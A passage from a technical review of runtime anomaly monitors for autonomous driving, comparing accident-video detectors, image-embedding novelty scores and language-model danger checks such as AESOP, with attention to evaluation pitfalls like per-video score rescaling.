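FOL does worse than guessing when the filming car leaves the road, which fits the blind spot of object-level detection. The behaviour detector helps a lot when another vehicle leaves the road, as intended, but hardly at all when one hits an obstacle. Ji and colleagues explain that the obstacle is often hidden and the tracker tends to lose the vehicle after the impact. FOL beats Xen on collisions between other vehicles when one is starting, stopping or stationary (0.752 against 0.705). The scene scores may dilute Xen's result, though the experiment doesn't test this.

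The roles of Xen's detectors overlap more than the design suggests. When the team used the detectors' scores to guess whether the filming car was involved in an accident, Xen was correct for 67.3% of the accidents that involved it and 57.7% of those that did not. A crash between two nearby cars can fill the picture and trigger the scene detector, while a jolt to the filming car makes other road users' paths look erratic.

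A detector can also give an accident frame a high score because of the wrong part of the picture. Yao and colleagues therefore devised a stricter version of AUROC that counts only the share of the anomaly score that falls on the road users involved. AnoPred's result fell from 0.675 on ordinary AUROC to 0.244 on the stricter version, and in one example it gave high scores to trees. Ji and colleagues report only ordinary AUROC.

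### How rescaling within a video inflates results

Earlier studies often rescaled the scores of each video to run from 0 to 1 before calculating AUROC:

rescaled score = (score − lowest in video) / (highest in video − lowest in video).

Ji and colleagues dropped this step and illustrated the problem with videos A and B below, in which frames 3 to 5 show an accident. Video C is an added example of an uneventful drive.

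| Video | Original scores, frames 1 to 5 | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 |
| B | 1.2, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 1.8 | 0.2, 0, 0.6, 1, 0.8 |
| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Videos A and B have six accident frames and four normal ones, which makes 24 pairs. The original scores put 18 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.75, because every accident frame in A scores lower than the normal frames in B. After rescaling, all 24 are in the right order and AUROC is 1. No monitor could rescale this way on the road, since it would need the highest score before the drive was over. Rescaling also assumes that every video contains an anomaly, so in video C it gives a harmless frame the same score as the worst moment of a crash.

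*A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023) lists published AUROCs on DoTA of 0.697 for FOL and 0.730 for FOL-Ensemble. Under the new protocol, these fall to 0.650 and 0.684. Rescaling may not account for the whole drop, because Ji and colleagues also restored test videos that earlier work had left out, including those with no detected road users, which are bound to hurt an object-level method such as FOL. AnoPred rose slightly, from the 0.675 reported by Yao and colleagues to 0.679, and now scores higher than FOL.

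Pooling unscaled frames from many videos has a drawback too. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, split the pooled figure into two parts,

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within videos + (1 − w) × AUROC across videos,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same video. In the four main benchmarks they studied, mostly outside driving, w was below 0.4%. Classifiers that gave every frame of a video the same score reached pooled AUROCs of up to 0.972, although they could not tell when anything happened. DoTA is probably less vulnerable, since every test video contains an accident and a detector gains little by picking out accident videos. Still, with 1,490 test videos, comparisons within a video must count for very little in Xen's 0.744. A separate figure for them would show how well Xen finds the moment of the accident.

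### Near misses and early warnings

Accident footage has clear advantages over altered tracks and staged driving because nobody scripted the events, the other drivers could react, and the annotators judged the events in the video without using the detector's own inputs. But it covers a narrow range of anomalies. For example, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone does not appear in DoTA as an anomaly, nor does a trailer carrying a tree.

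The test also gives little information about false alarms in everyday driving. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 flagged frames an hour. Ji and colleagues do not report how many accidents Xen detects at that rate. They mention that harmless but abrupt driving, such as an aggressive lane change by the filming car, can raise the score as much as an accident does.

AUROC also does not measure how early a warning comes. The anomaly is labelled as starting when the accident becomes inevitable, so a warning at that moment can at best reduce the harm. If a detector noticed the danger two seconds earlier, when braking might still have prevented the accident, AUROC would treat its warning as a false alarm. In one example, Xen's score rises sooner than those of two other methods before the car hits a pair of roadblocks, but the paper does not report an average warning time.

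Xen's smoothing probably delays its warnings. The interaction and behaviour scores pass through a second-order Butterworth low-pass filter with a cut-off of 0.2 Hz before they reach the Kalman filter. The Butterworth filter delays slow changes by √2/(2π × 0.2), or about 1.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 15 metres in that time.

Simulation can supply dangerous situations that do not end in a crash. In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) trained an anomaly detector on more than 30,000 frames of normal simulated driving and tested it on 13 scenarios in which the car ahead braked suddenly. Its AUROC was 0.670 with bounding boxes from an object detector and 0.791 with perfect boxes from the simulator, so finding the vehicles was a large part of the difficulty, at least in this setting. Xen also depends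 on detected boxes, and Ji and colleagues expect it to perform worse at night and in bad weather.

Labelled examples help considerably in detecting accidents. In *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models*, Orlova, Kerssies and colleagues (2025) trained a video network on labelled accidents. It reached an AUROC of 0.884 on DoTA, and 0.850 when the labels came from a different accident dataset. Xen, trained without accident labels, reached 0.744. The 0.850 result suggests that what a network learns from some accidents carries over to others, but both datasets consist of crashes and similar events, so it is not evidence about other kinds of unfamiliar behaviour.

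## Camera images compared with the perception system's training set

A network that interprets camera images can misread a scene in which everyone is driving normally because the scene looks unlike its training images. Keser and colleagues therefore treat the perception network's training set as normal data and images from other datasets as anomalies. Their monitor requires the training images but no access to the network, which a supplier may keep secret.

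Tests on camera images cover two kinds of change from the perception system's training set. A semantic shift introduces a type of object that the training set lacks, such as a crate on the road. A covariate shift changes how familiar things look, as fog or darkness does.

Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, trace the comparison of camera images with training data back to 1993, when Pomerleau reconstructed a driving network's input image and used the error to judge how far to trust the network. Richter and Roy also used reconstruction in 2017, with a separate autoencoder running alongside the driving network. Instead of reconstructing images, Ranjbar and colleagues trained an encoder to tell each training image apart from all the others, then fitted a single probability distribution to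 the embeddings. Keser and colleagues also score embeddings, but they don't train the encoder.

### Encoders and detectors

The normal data is the Cityscapes training set, a collection of German street scenes. The embeddings come from four families of frozen, general-purpose encoders. CLIP was trained to match 400 million internet images with their captions. DINO and its successor DINOv2 were trained on images alone, and Grounding DINO was trained to find objects described in words. These families come in several sizes, for a total of 19 encoders.

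Keser and colleagues fit five detectors to each encoder's embeddings: average cosine similarity, similarity to the mean embedding, a one-class SVM, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow. They choose the detectors' settings using only normal images, then test the detectors on a mix of unseen Cityscapes images and images from one of the other datasets.

The detectors are fitted without anomalies, but the encoders' training collections probably contain many photographs of crates, animals and snow. The monitor therefore detects things that are new to Cityscapes, even if the encoder has probably been trained on similar images. That prior training probably helps a good deal, since autoencoders that the team trained on Cityscapes alone reached AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.77 on real road obstacles.

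### New objects on the road

The real obstacles come from Lost and Found, a set of pictures of cargo and other small hazards on German streets. The second test uses Cityscapes images to which a generative model added new objects. The table gives AUROCs for one encoder from each family.

| Anomalies | Encoder | Average similarity | One-class SVM | Gaussian mixture | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
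| Real obstacles | CLIP (RN50x64) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Real obstacles | DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Real obstacles | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Real obstacles | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Painted-in objects | CLIP (RN50x64) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Painted-in objects | DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
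| Painted-in objects | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Painted-in objects | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Grounding DINO paired with the flow performs best in both tests. With average similarity, the same encoder does only slightly better than guessing on the painted-in objects, so its embeddings must contain information about the objects that this simpler score does not capture.

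A plausible reason is that the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the embeddings of ordinary street scenes have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A new object that shifts an embedding by 1 in the narrow direction hardly changes its angle to the other embeddings, but moves it ten standard deviations. A density model can detect this shift because it learns the spread in each direction. The Gaussian mixture's result of 0.76, between the other two, fits this explanation.

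The flow is not the best detector for every encoder, though. On real obstacles it lowers CLIP's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88, and DINOv2 does best with average similarity. Engineers with only normal data could not tell which detector suits their encoder, and Keser and colleagues know the best pair only because they had anomalies to test on. However, Grounding DINO with the flow also does well in most of the weather tests, so the choice does not depend on a single set of anomalies.

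If all embeddings have the same length, an image's average similarity to the normal images is a constant multiple of its similarity to their mean, so both scores must rank images identically and should have the same AUROC. Their AUROCs agree to within 0.01 on the painted-in objects but differ by up to 0.08 on real obstacles, with the same encoders and the same normal data. Keser and colleagues do not explain why.

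They also compared their monitor with seven methods that use the internal values or outputs of a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car. The best of these, GradNorm, reached 0.80 on real obstacles and 0.45 on painted-in ones. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, criticises driving research for trying only a narrow range of detectors. This comparison is unusually broad by that standard.

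### Fog, rain and darkness

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, lists large pre-trained networks of this kind as a way to detect covariate shift without further training. Keser and colleagues' results support this for strong changes in appearance, but less so for slight ones. The table shows the share of anomalies that each encoder, paired with the flow, misses when the monitor flags 5% of normal images.

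| Test images | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Denser artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

The artificial rain puts drops on the camera lens, while the "real rain" images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Keser and colleagues suggest that this is why Grounding DINO misses none of the artificial rain images but about a third of the "real rain" images. A test on artificial rain alone would have greatly overstated its performance.

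Whether these misses matter depends on the perception network. If it works as well in light fog as in clear weather, accepting a slightly foggy image does no harm. Keser and colleagues did not measure the network's accuracy on these images, so the table shows only how well novelty was detected.

General-purpose encoders are not always better in bad weather. One comparison used encoders with the same ResNet-50 architecture. The version trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, detected the denser fog with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for CLIP's version. On real obstacles, CLIP's version did better, with 0.82 compared with 0.75.

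DINOv2 has the highest miss rate of the three encoders in every row. Yet *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 beat other general-purpose encoders by a large margin at spotting unfamiliar subjects in everyday photographs. An encoder's ranking on standard image tests is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on fog and rain.

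### Recognising the camera or the city

Detection is nearly perfect when new objects and new surroundings occur together. With the flow, CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO miss at most 1% of images from the Indian Driving Dataset and from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a collection of images of unusual road obstacles. Keser and colleagues expected this because two shifts together take an image further from the training data than one.

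Every Indian image counts as an anomaly, and the Indian images differ from Cityscapes in more than their traffic. A monitor could get a perfect score by recognising the camera, the image processing or the buildings. This is a realistic concern, because *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) shows that the similarity of two images' embeddings depends on the camera model and JPEG compression as well as on the images' content. The video model that Pavuluri and colleagues tested on driving clips also did much better when the routine and review-worthy clips came from different datasets.

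The concern applies to the other tests to varying degrees. The real bad-weather images come from the ACDC dataset, which pairs each one with a clear-weather image of the same place. These clear-weather images are the normal data for those tests, so recognising the city would not help the monitor. The images of real obstacles come from separate recordings, though in similar streets and conditions. The generative model used to paint in objects may leave traces in the image. Having it repaint a patch of ordinary road would test whether the monitor flags those traces.

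In earlier experiments, Ranjbar and colleagues trained their monitor on clear daytime images from BDD100k, an American driving dataset, and tested it on other images from the same dataset.

| Anomalies | Autoencoder | Monitor by Ranjbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Night | 0.780 | 0.804 |

These AUROCs are much lower than most of those in the newer study, but the encoder here was smaller and some of the labels were wrong or debatable. For example, several images labelled as rainy seem to show clear days. The gap is therefore weak evidence that switching datasets makes the task easier.

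There is also evidence that changing the camera can have little effect on an encoder's features. *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues), an earlier version of the work, compared BDD100k's clear daytime images with pictures from Karlsruhe in Germany. The German pictures, mostly taken on clear days, were closer to the American training images than BDD100k's own cloudy, rainy, foggy and snowy ones were. The paper used a different encoder, so this doesn't settle the matter for CLIP or Grounding DINO. Running the newer monitor on ordinary German street scenes from an unfamiliar camera would settle it.

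Recognising an unfamiliar camera has some use, since the perception network may well perform worse with it. But a monitor that reacts mainly to the camera would flag every image from a new vehicle model, so it could not pick out the difficult ones.

### Keeping only the most familiar images

Keser and colleagues ran three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on the Indian images to test whether unusual images are also riskier. They used Grounding DINO and the flow to rank the images by familiarity, then measured the networks' accuracy on the most familiar 75%, 50% and 25%.

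The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 100.

| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
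| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Accuracy rises at every step for all three networks, although the monitor uses no information from inside them. This is better evidence of a link between novelty and error than any of the detection results. All the images come from the same dataset, so the rise cannot be explained by the monitor recognising which dataset an image came from.

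The link is fairly weak, however. If mIoU averaged like an ordinary score, which is only roughly true, the ResNet-50 network would score about 40 on the least familiar quarter of the images and 49 on the most familiar quarter. The network does somewhat worse on average on the images the monitor picks out, but it doesn't fail on them as a group. A second measure, mean accuracy, even falls slightly for two of the three networks between the 50% and 25% steps.

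Part of the gain may also come from easier scenes. The most familiar images could show emptier roads, which any network would label more accurately. Training a segmentation network on Indian images and testing it on the same quarter of the images would help separate the two explanations. If its accuracy rose as much, the score would be measuring how easy a scene is more than how familiar it is.

Gaining 5.8 points of mIoU requires rejecting three out of four images, and the vehicle still has to drive through the scenes they show. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that their test amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable backup driver. They also mention stopping the vehicle or passing the image to a slower, more accurate model. At this rejection rate, the vehicle would depend on one of these fallbacks most of the time.

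### A threshold chosen with anomalies

Keser and colleagues used a few anomalous images to set the threshold. This does not affect the AUROCs or the miss rates at 5% false alarms, for which the threshold is set from normal images alone. It does matter for a monitor in a vehicle, because a threshold that separates a few snowy images from normal ones may be too lenient to catch light fog, and an engineer preparing for unknown conditions cannot know which anomalous images to use.

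Setting the threshold from normal data alone would avoid this problem but would not have worked for the segmentation test. A threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images rejects practically all the Indian ones, including the quarter with the highest segmentation accuracy. Keser and colleagues could keep a chosen share of the Indian images only because they had the whole collection to rank, which a vehicle arriving in India would not have.

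A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for most uses, and Keser and colleagues do not report miss rates at lower false-alarm rates. Processing fewer images would reduce the number of flags and the heavy computing load. The larger Grounding DINO encoder processes only about 16 images a second on a data-centre graphics card.

### Movement between images

A single image contains little information about how road users are moving. A pedestrian standing at the kerb and one about to run into the road can look almost identical, and so can a car waiting at a junction and one entering it at speed. An image of a wrong-way driver does show the car facing the wrong way for its lane, but that is a small detail in an embedding of the whole scene. Keser and colleagues did not test the monitor on abnormal driving, so its good results on crates and snow are weak evidence that it would detect a tailgater or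 a wrong-way driver.

Using several consecutive images might improve detection. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a version of their monitor on images without pedestrians and treated images with pedestrians as anomalies. The AUROC was 0.726 with single images and 0.792 with three consecutive images plus the driver's actions, such as slowing down or turning. It is unclear which addition helped because both were made at once, but the driver's reaction to a pedestrian may have been the more useful clue. The test also measured only whether the monitor could detect the presence of pedestrians, not whether it could detect unusual behaviour by them.

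## Language-model embeddings followed by a slower check for danger

The image monitor flags anything that looks unfamiliar, even if it is harmless, and a vehicle that slowed down or stopped each time would be of little use. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) tries to solve this with a system called AESOP. A fast detector looks for anything unusual, and a large language model then assesses whether it is dangerous. Meanwhile, a planner makes sure that the robot can still reach safety whatever the result. The experiments mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but the November 2026 survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* still uses AESOP as an example of runtime monitoring.

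### Turning a scene into text

AESOP's detector works on a text description of the scene. An object detector lists the visible objects in short phrases, and software inserts them into a template that describes the robot, its task and the monitor's purpose. A text encoder turns the whole passage into an embedding. Sinha and colleagues found that they needed the template because the embedding of an object label alone did not capture how the object relates to the robot and its surroundings. For example, a traffic light on a truck is unusual even though both objects are ordinary.

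The simplest score for a new embedding z is the nearest-neighbour score from the first section without its constant:

s(z) = −maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ).

In most experiments the team used the five closest matches instead of one. For a chosen false-alarm rate α, the threshold is

τ = the smallest t for which at least (1 − α)N of the scores s₋ᵢ(zᵢ) are ≤ t,

where N is the number of stored embeddings and s₋ᵢ(zᵢ) compares embedding i with all the others. The team usually set α to 0.05.

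Leaving out one embedding at a time works badly for video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Suppose each frame has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to its neighbours but only 0.90 to anything in another recording. The threshold will be about −0.99, so a normal drive on a new road will score about −0.90 and set off constant false alarms. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) therefore leave out the whole recording that a frame comes from, which would put the threshold at about −0.90 in this example.

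### Embeddings compared with step-by-step reasoning

Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on invented scene descriptions for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. The anomalies in the driverless taxi's 840 scenes included a blank speed limit sign. The air taxi's 18,400 scenes had subtler anomalies, such as a large swarming flock of birds in a set where a flying bird was normal. The table shows accuracy for the air taxi.

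| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings from MPNet (110 million parameters) | 0.93 |
| Embeddings from Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.94 |
| Embeddings from OpenAI's Ada 002 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, answering immediately | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.86 |

The comparison gave the embeddings an advantage because the stored scenes contained practically every object and combination that counted as normal, while GPT-4 had no such record and had to guess what this particular air taxi normally encountered. Sinha and colleagues considered it unreasonable to give GPT-4 the record, partly because prompt lengths were limited at the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to know what is normal for a robot than that embeddings work better than reasoning.

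On a small computer suitable for a drone, object detection and MPNet together took 0.053 seconds, or about 19 scenes a second. A step-by-step answer from GPT-4 over the network took 18.9 seconds on average, about 357 times as long. But Mistral, the only text encoder that performed well in the driving tests described below, was slower than MPNet. It took 0.32 seconds for the embedding alone, which allows only about three scenes a second.

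### Deciding whether an anomaly matters

When the detector flags a scene, AESOP sends the description to a language model, which either lets the robot continue or picks one of several safe alternatives. Sinha and colleagues tested this step separately on anomalies from the air taxi data. Some were dangerous, such as a fighter jet, and some were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies recognised | Harmless anomalies judged dangerous |
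|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 clearly better, but the response took 18.9 seconds, which is a long delay in flight. For the tests on a real drone, the team used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average but dismissed nearly one in five dangerous anomalies in this test.

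### A planner that keeps its options open

A robot can travel a long way in three seconds, and by then it may no longer be able to stop or turn aside. AESOP's planner therefore repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead. Each time, it computes one path that continues the task and one path to each of several recovery regions, such as an alternative landing site. Two conditions tie the paths together:

- The first control input is the same on every path, so continuing the task for one more step never rules out the planned recoveries.
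- The recovery paths stay identical for K steps, where K is the longest time the language model should need.

After an alarm, the robot follows the shared part of the recovery paths, usually slowing down. When the answer arrives, it either resumes its task or takes the branch to the chosen region.

In 500 simulated drone flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP always reached the region the language model had chosen. A planner that kept recovery paths available but did not allow for the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. This is good evidence for planning around the delay, but it doesn't show that the language model chose well, because any region it picked counted as correct.

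Sinha and colleagues also prove that the robot will be in the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the planning horizon, and will stay there. The proof needs several assumptions:

- At the start, the planner can find a path to at least one recovery region.
- The robot moves exactly as the planner's model predicts.
- Once inside a recovery region, the robot can remain there indefinitely without breaking any constraint.
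- The language model answers within K steps.

The real drone did not fully meet them. The planner's model left out the cushion of air that builds up under a drone near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on its alternative site. The team set K to 4.3 seconds because 95% of 500 trial queries finished within that time, so roughly one answer in 20 should arrive too late. None did during the flights, but Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do if an answer is late.

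The third assumption is the hardest to meet on a road. A landed drone can stay where it is, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is safe only if other drivers avoid it, so the constraints would have to cover their behaviour too.

The flights were demonstrations. The drone diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and flew to a holding zone when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, but GPT-3.5 judged it harmless and the drone landed as planned. For these flights, the team chose the threshold using data that included anomalies, so that the detector would catch at least 90% of them. The threshold that Keser and colleagues used for camera images was also not based on normal data alone.

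### Real incidents recreated in a simulator

For driving, Sinha and colleagues used scenes from the same research group's earlier project, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023). The scenes recreate two kinds of reported incident in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one, a Tesla repeatedly braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In the other, a Tesla mistook unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck for working ones. The simulated car obeys every stop sign and traffic light it detects, and in all the recreated cases it stopped somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway.

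Such incidents make good test cases because nobody had to imagine them and each anomaly demonstrably causes a driving error, at least in this simple simulated car. They also consist of familiar objects in the wrong place, so a detector that looks only for unfamiliar objects should miss them. The main weakness is that there are only two kinds, both well known to the people who built the monitors.

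The table shows how well different methods recognised the anomalies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes accepted. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The Mahalanobis detector uses features from the car's own object detector and measures how far a scene is from the average normal case, adjusted for the spread of the normal data.

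| Method | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Corrected text | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| MPNet embeddings | Corrected text | 69% | 5% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | Text | 74% | 19% | 0.78 |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V, step by step | Image | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Image | 40% | 13% | 0.64 |

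Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.94 only with corrected scene descriptions. The object detector often described a real stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", which made normal scenes sound like the one with the billboard, and it sometimes missed the anomaly altogether. Sinha and colleagues removed the false detections and added the missing ones to match what was really in the scene. With the uncorrected descriptions, Mistral's accuracy fell to 0.70, well below GPT-4V's. The researchers attribute the errors to the artificial look of the simulated images and expect a well-engineered vehicle to have a more reliable object detector. That may be so, but object detectors are most likely to go wrong in strange scenes.

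CLIP needs no description and did as well as GPT-4V, but the stored normal scenes came from the same routes as the anomalies. When the team removed those routes from the stored data, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, because it reacted to unfamiliar surroundings. Mistral's rate also rose, from 5% to 19%, although Sinha and colleagues describe the text-based detectors as unaffected by such changes.

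Ronecker and colleagues used the same simulated incidents to test a method that can also locate the anomaly. It divides each image into 256 patches, embeds them with DINOv2 and compares each with patches from normal drives. A variant that averages the embeddings over whole objects performed better. It detected 54% of the traffic-light anomalies and 17% of the stop-sign anomalies, with false-alarm rates of 17% and 11%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, detected 30% and 12% with fewer false alarms. In one case it described the billboard as a useful safety reminder and did not flag it as an anomaly.

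These rates are far below those Sinha and colleagues report, although differences in prompts, thresholds and scoring rule out a direct comparison. The detector probably did poorly on stop signs because a stop sign on a billboard still looks like a stop sign when examined separately from its surroundings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes more generally that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a monitor has to make.

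### Misses that a second check cannot repair

Checking for danger separately is a sensible reply to the complaint that most novelty is harmless. But the language model assesses only what the detector has flagged, so it can remove false alarms and cannot recover a miss. In fact it adds misses of its own:

share of dangerous scenes acted on = share flagged × share of those judged dangerous.

Mistral flagged 95% of the anomalies in CARLA, and GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous ones in the air taxi data. If both rates held in the same setting, the system would act on about 85% of dangerous scenes. False interventions would fall from 5% of normal scenes to about 0.5%, assuming that GPT-4 wrongly judged a tenth of the flagged normal scenes dangerous. With MPNet and GPT-3.5, the combination that was fast enough for the drone, the same calculation has the system acting on about 57% of dangerous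 scenes and 1.4% of normal ones. These figures are only illustrative, because no experiment ran the complete system on a car. All the CARLA anomalies required an intervention, so they could not be used to test whether a language model recognises harmless ones.

An engineer could lower the threshold to catch more anomalies and use the language model to rule out the extra false alarms. But the robot would still slow down while it waits for each answer. At ten scenes a second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces one flag every two seconds on average, and each answer takes three seconds or more. Flags tend to come in clusters, so a car would not be waiting all the time, but it might wait often.

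Both checks also rely on the same description, so if the object detector misses a child behind a parked car, neither the text encoder nor the language model receives information about the child. The descriptions mostly name objects and their locations, not their speeds. A tailgater may be described as a car behind and a wrong-way driver as a car ahead, and both phrases are common in normal data. The CARLA tests with billboards and trucks therefore provide little evidence about whether the checks can detect abnormal behaviour by road users.

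### Comparing scenes with a list of dangers

Some of the same researchers have since moved the slow reasoning to before the emergency. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, present FORTRESS, which asks a language model in advance what could go wrong in a given environment. The answers are short phrases such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system embeds each phrase as f and treats a new description z as unsafe if

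1 − cos(z, f) < Δ,

where Δ is set so that nearly all descriptions of safe scenes are further from the phrase than that. An unusual scene that resembles none of the dangers passes. FORTRESS still needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and it then uses these comparisons to plan a path that avoids unsafe places.

On invented descriptions of driving scenes, the best encoder recognised 83% of unsafe scenes and accepted 98% of safe ones when the reference was a list of about ten dangers. When the reference was the single word "safe", the same encoder recognised only 25% of unsafe scenes. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, asked about each scene directly, recognised 88% of unsafe scenes and accepted 85% of safe ones. Comparing embeddings took 0.011 seconds on a drone's computer, while preparing the list took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the language model.

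This supports the earlier finding from Jiao, Calvert and colleagues that normal data is more useful once somebody has specified which direction is dangerous. Because FORTRESS relies on a list of dangers, it can miss any that resemble nothing on the list. The choice of encoder also matters. The encoder that did best on driving scenes had a balanced accuracy of only 0.66 on data from a walking robot, where another reached 0.90.

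*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) builds a similar list from recorded failures, including dashcam videos of crashes. A language model explains each failure and then groups the explanations into types that a monitor can watch for. The list is therefore based on events that really happened, but the method no longer works from normal data alone.

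### AESOP on the road, and its successors

*AutoAgent0* (2026) provides the most direct test of AESOP's design in driving, adapting it as a baseline for its own system. The test uses Fail2Drive, a set of paired routes in CARLA. One route in each pair is ordinary, and the other contains an unfamiliar hazard. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The table gives averages over 80 pairs, with one run per route.

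| System | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| With a rule that brakes at unsafe distances | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| With adapted AESOP | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| With adapted AESOP and more manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| With AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

Adding AESOP made the car drive worse, even on ordinary routes, where the score fell from 70.3 to 56.3. This fits the developers' explanation that frequent interventions delayed the car. The result is stronger evidence against this adaptation than against the original design. The adaptation used a small text encoder, and MPNet, another small encoder, had already performed poorly on complex scenes in CARLA. The adaptation also replaced the recovery regions with stopping places that do not satisfy the proof's assumptions. Still, a high false-alarm rate would cause the same delays in any version.

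AutoAgent0 uses rules to check the driving model's proposed paths for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors, rather than looking for novelty. It uses a language model only if every proposal fails. The language model chooses among 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left, and the rules then check the resulting path. This step mainly helped by getting the car moving again. In a separate comparison on all 200 routes, it raised the success rate from 74.0% to 83.4%, but also raised collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route.

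*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors driving models that produce written reasoning along with a path, and checks whether the two are consistent. A model could pass this check and still be wrong about the scene if its reasoning and path contain the same mistake.

Newer language models have not removed the delay. In AutoAgent0's tests, Claude Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and GPT-6 Astra took 4.4. Both were slower than GPT-3.5 was for the drone, although they also had to process images. A car at 50 km/h covers about 65 metres in 4.7 seconds. The simulator paused during these requests, and the developers acknowledge that their results do not show that the car would be safe while waiting for an answer on a real road.

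## Whether unusual embeddings predict driving failures

Most of the tests described so far check whether a detector picks out cases that researchers chose as anomalies, not whether the driving system would have handled those cases badly. When camera images were filtered by novelty, segmentation networks made somewhat more mistakes on the unfamiliar ones, which hints at a link between novelty and failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested the link directly by scoring monitors on the errors of two driving models.

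### Novelty and failure

A scene is novel if it is unlike the normal data, while a failure is an error by the driving system. Either can occur without the other. A planner may steer correctly past a trailer carrying a tree, and it may make an error at an ordinary junction that resembles thousands in its training data.

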